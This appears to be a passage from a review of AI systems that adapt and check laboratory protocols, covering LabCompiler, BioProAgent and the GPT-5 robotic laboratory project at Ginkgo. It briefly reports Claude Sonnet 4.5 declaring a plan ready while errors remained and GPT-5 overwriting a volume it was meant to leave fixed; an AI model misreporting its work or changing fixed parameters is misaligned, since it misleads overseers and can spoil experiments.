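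4. If the repair fails, the model receives both versions and the reasons, and tries again.

After 12 unsuccessful rounds, the system marks the protocol as unresolved and doesn't send it to the machines. If a repair corrects the number of tubes but drops a wash, the comparison should reject that version even if the model reports no problems, because the model can't override the system's fixed checks. This is an advantage over the self-review in *PRISM*, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared a plan ready although both lids were still closed.

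LabCompiler can also use a memory of past errors. To build it, the team had the system repair 400 faulty protocols, compared the results with the correct versions, and saved general advice about what to look for. None of the 400 came from the same source protocols as the test.

The table gives repair scores out of 100. All three columns use the same underlying model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Error | Model alone | LabCompiler | LabCompiler with memory |
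|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced parameter or reagent | 35.0 | 54.0 | 63.9 |
| Contradiction between steps | 47.7 | 64.0 | 72.4 |
| Deleted step | 37.3 | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Vague instruction | 23.7 | 30.6 | 35.3 |
| **Average of planted errors** | **35.9** | **46.9** | **54.0** |
| Natural errors by student teams | 39.5 | 45.8 | 55.5 |

The repeated checking accounts for about half of the first gain. On a sample of 400 protocols, LabCompiler scored 40.9 with only one attempt and 47.0 with the full cycle. Scores rose by 10.4 points for contradictions and 9.1 for replaced items, but only 1.7 for deleted steps. Comparing a repair with the original makes contradictions easier to resolve, but it helps less with deleted steps because they are missing from the original too.

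The memory raised the score on the students' own mistakes by nearly ten points, slightly more than on planted errors. This is the best evidence that the memory contains useful advice, because the team built it from planted errors, and a gain on those alone could have come from learning how the team plants them.

Without the memory, LabCompiler did little better than the strongest models on their own. Claude Opus 5 averaged 45.4 with no repair cycle, and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent averaged 46.8. The repair cycle made a weaker model about as good as the leading ones, but the team didn't report how much it would help Opus 5.

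Because the system chooses smaller changes over larger ones, it might repair a draft that combines Q5 with Taq's settings by putting Taq back. A laboratory using such a loop would need to add "we have no Taq" to the conditions every repair must meet. Li and colleagues also note that "verified" in their system means only that a protocol has passed these checks, and they have not yet tried the repaired protocols in a laboratory.

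### Fixed rules for machines and experiments

Ordinary software can check a machine's limits without relying on a language model's judgement. *BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the limits of 22 instruments in a form that software can apply. One centrifuge, for example, accepts forces from 500 to 15,000 × g. Other rules cover combinations. For instance, a plate must be sealed before it is shaken, and a tube must hold more liquid than the pipette will remove.

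BioProAgent has a language model write the experiment and then the machine commands, while a fixed flowchart sets the order of work. The model can't skip the flowchart's check, which blocks any command that breaks a serious rule and sends the model back to fix it.

The headline result is a score of 95.6% for physical compliance, compared with 21.0% for ReAct, a standard type of agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools. The figure is not the share of experiments that obeyed every rule. For each experiment,

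compliance = 1 − 0.2 × serious violations − 0.05 × warnings

with a minimum of zero. An average of 95.6% could therefore mean nearly one warning per experiment, or one serious violation in every four or five.

The comparison with ReAct also makes the task look harder than it was. The table shows scores, in percent, for four ways of using the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. Parameter accuracy measures how closely the commands matched the correct amounts, times and other settings.

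| Method | Physical compliance | Parameter accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 99.6 | 28.7 |
| ReAct | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| AutoGPT, another standard agent | 91.1 | 46.8 |
| BioProAgent | 95.6 | 61.0 |

The model alone had the highest compliance because it wrote simple, cautious commands that broke few rules but often contained the wrong settings. BioProAgent got more of the settings right while keeping compliance high. ReAct had access to the same rule checker but often didn't use it, which is a good reason to run such checks automatically.

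Reasoning models may need less of this structure. On 30 sets of commands with planted errors, BioProAgent fixed 90% and the standard agents fixed none. But DeepSeek-V3.2 fixed 93% without BioProAgent when its thinking mode was on. With BioProAgent added, the model still fixed 93% but took more than six times as long. BioProAgent also lowered the model's success rate on nine long protocols from 100% to 56%, apparently because the model's written thinking filled up its working context. The limits are still useful, since software can check the finished commands whichever model wrote them.

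A repair can satisfy the rules and still spoil the experiment. In one of the team's examples, a protocol called for 15 minutes at 25,000 × g on a centrifuge that could reach only 15,000 × g. BioProAgent lowered the force but left the time unchanged. At the lower force, a similar rotor would need about 25 minutes to match the original spin, so stopping at 15 might leave some of the material in the liquid. The correction removed an equipment error but introduced a propagation failure that no rule about the centrifuge's maximum speed could detect.

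Catching that error requires rules about the experiment as well as the machine. For the PCR example, one rule might limit Q5's extension to 30 seconds per kilobase, and another might reject a blunt-ended product for TA cloning. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a system with rules of this kind for pipetting robots and reports that existing protocol-writing agents don't enforce them. The system also monitors the robot during the run. However, someone has to write the rules for each type of experiment, and they are least likely to cover an unusual substitute.

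A specialised programming language can rule out some errors before a protocol is run. *Towards autonomous biology* describes a language whose compiler translates a protocol into instructions only if the units and the state of the materials are consistent. The team used it in the laboratory to move a chemical separation from one kind of liquid chromatography machine to a higher-pressure kind. This is one of the few equipment changes in this field tested on real samples.

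### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's robotic laboratory

The most extensive evidence from real experiments comes from a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 spent six months designing recipes for cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins without living cells, by mixing DNA with an extract of broken-up bacteria and many salts, buffers, energy sources and building blocks. The aim was to make a green fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible.

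GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. A typical plate held 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each, plus controls and samples of known concentration. Ginkgo's robots mixed the reactions, incubated them and measured their glow. The results then went back to GPT-5 for the next round, and there were six rounds in all. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

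GPT-5 could not send the robots free text. It had to describe each plate in a fixed data format, and a program built with Pydantic, a software library for checking data, tested the description at three levels:

- *Plate:* the layout, the reserved columns, and the number and position of the controls.
- *Sample:* the required number of copies of each mixture.
- *Reagent list:* whether each reagent was in the inventory, and whether its volume was within the allowed range.

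In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), designs that failed a check never reached the robots. The paper says this prevented "paper experiments", which look plausible in writing but can't be carried out by the robots.

The inventory check stopped GPT-5 from designing experiments with reagents the laboratory didn't have. The model could suggest a new reagent in its notes but couldn't use it until the laboratory had bought it and added it to the list. It suggested more than 20, and several ended up in the best recipes. The laboratory couldn't buy most of the enzymes it suggested, so those never appeared in a design. The same check would stop a protocol from calling for Taq after the laboratory has run out, if someone has updated the list.

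### The two flawed plates

Buntz (2026) reported in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws, and the paper confirms the number and the causes.

In one design, GPT-5 changed a volume that it was supposed to leave fixed. Each 20 µl reaction included 2 µl of basic buffer, 2 µl of DNA and 5 µl of cell extract, which left 11 µl for the reagents that GPT-5 could choose. GPT-5 overwrote the buffer's volume to make room for more of those reagents. The volumes it listed stayed within the limit, but the actual reactions exceeded 20 µl, presumably because the machine still added the full 2 µl of buffer. The team then changed the format check to prevent this.

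The other flaw was in GPT-5's code for converting nanolitres to microlitres, which divided by a million instead of a thousand, so 1,500 nl would become 0.0015 µl instead of 1.5 µl. Of the reagents GPT-5 had chosen, only glucose and ribose reached the wells, which made no protein. A format that converted the units itself would have avoided the mistake, and so would a rule that every reaction must contain the building blocks of RNA.

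Two plates in 480 is about 0.4%, but that is the rate after the check removed other faulty designs. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed, partly because some failed. The paper doesn't report how many failed, so nobody can calculate how often GPT-5 made errors or what share the check caught. The count also includes only fundamental flaws that somebody noticed. A mixture that made little protein didn't count as a flaw, since trying unpromising mixtures is part of such a search.

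The rate would probably be higher for an ordinary protocol adaptation. GPT-5 only chose amounts for one fixed procedure, so it could not omit a buffer exchange or load a plate into a closed machine. All the authors were current or former employees of the two companies that paid for the work, but they disclosed both flawed plates and what caused the flaws.

### The work that people did

People chose the problem, set the goal and decided which parts of the experiment GPT-5 could control. Ginkgo's staff wrote the data format, its checks and all the machine instructions. They also made the cell extract and stock solutions, loaded the robots and monitored the runs.

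People also handled the changes that most resembled an ordinary substitution. After the early plates, GPT-5 wrote notes criticising the variation of more than 40% between wells that should have given the same result. The staff then diluted three stock solutions so that the dispenser could measure them more accurately. They also switched to a different form of maltodextrin, a sugar-based energy source, and made the tyrosine stock more alkaline to keep it dissolved. The typical variation fell to 17%. GPT-5 helped to identify the problem, but people worked out how to adapt the reagents to the machine and tested the new stocks by hand.

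It is less clear how much GPT-5 contributed to the lower cost. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 got internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the record it was meant to beat. The team also introduced better DNA and a better cell extract in that round. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory held the record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own, according to Buntz.

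GPT-5 proposed one of the most important substitutions before it had access to Jewett's paper. The reaction needs nucleotides to make RNA, and the usual form, with three phosphate groups, is expensive. GPT-5 suggested a cheaper form with only one phosphate group, which was also central to the savings in Jewett's recipe. This shows that a model can propose a good substitute, but the laboratory still had to test whether this one worked and how much to add.

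OpenAI acknowledges that the project still needed people to improve the protocol and handle reagents, and that the results cover one protein and one type of cell-free system. When the team tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins, only six showed up on a standard gel.

### Valid, in stock and still wrong

A design can use the right format, include only available reagents, stay within every machine's limits and still fail because the chemistry is wrong. This happened when GPT-5 looked for cheaper alternatives to the reaction's four nucleotides, AMP, GMP, CMP and UMP. Adenosine could replace part of the AMP, and guanine with ribose could replace the GMP. The obvious next step, replacing CMP and UMP with simpler related compounds, failed. Inventory and volume checks could not have predicted which swaps would work, because all of them were equally valid as instructions.

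Adding a second model as a critic didn't clearly solve the problem. In the first three rounds, another language model played a senior scientist and scored GPT-5's designs. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low scores, and costs fell in two later rounds that had no scoring. The critic might still have caught some gross errors, but Smith and colleagues could not show that a higher score meant a better design.

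Simulation can also miss these failures. *PRISM*, from Argonne, has a researcher review every protocol that passes its simulation, partly because a model may fix a collision in a way that undermines the experiment scientifically.

Some systems use the results of real experiments to correct a protocol. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) describes ProtoPilot, which checks the protocol and the machine code separately, then revises both after laboratory tests. These tests can reveal errors that no earlier check could catch, but only after reagents and samples have been used.

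Ginkgo could tolerate failures and learn from them because an unsuccessful mixture usually used up only four of the 384 wells on a plate. A scientist with a single irreplaceable sample would need to try the adapted protocol on spare material first, with a control that shows the result to expect if the protocol works.
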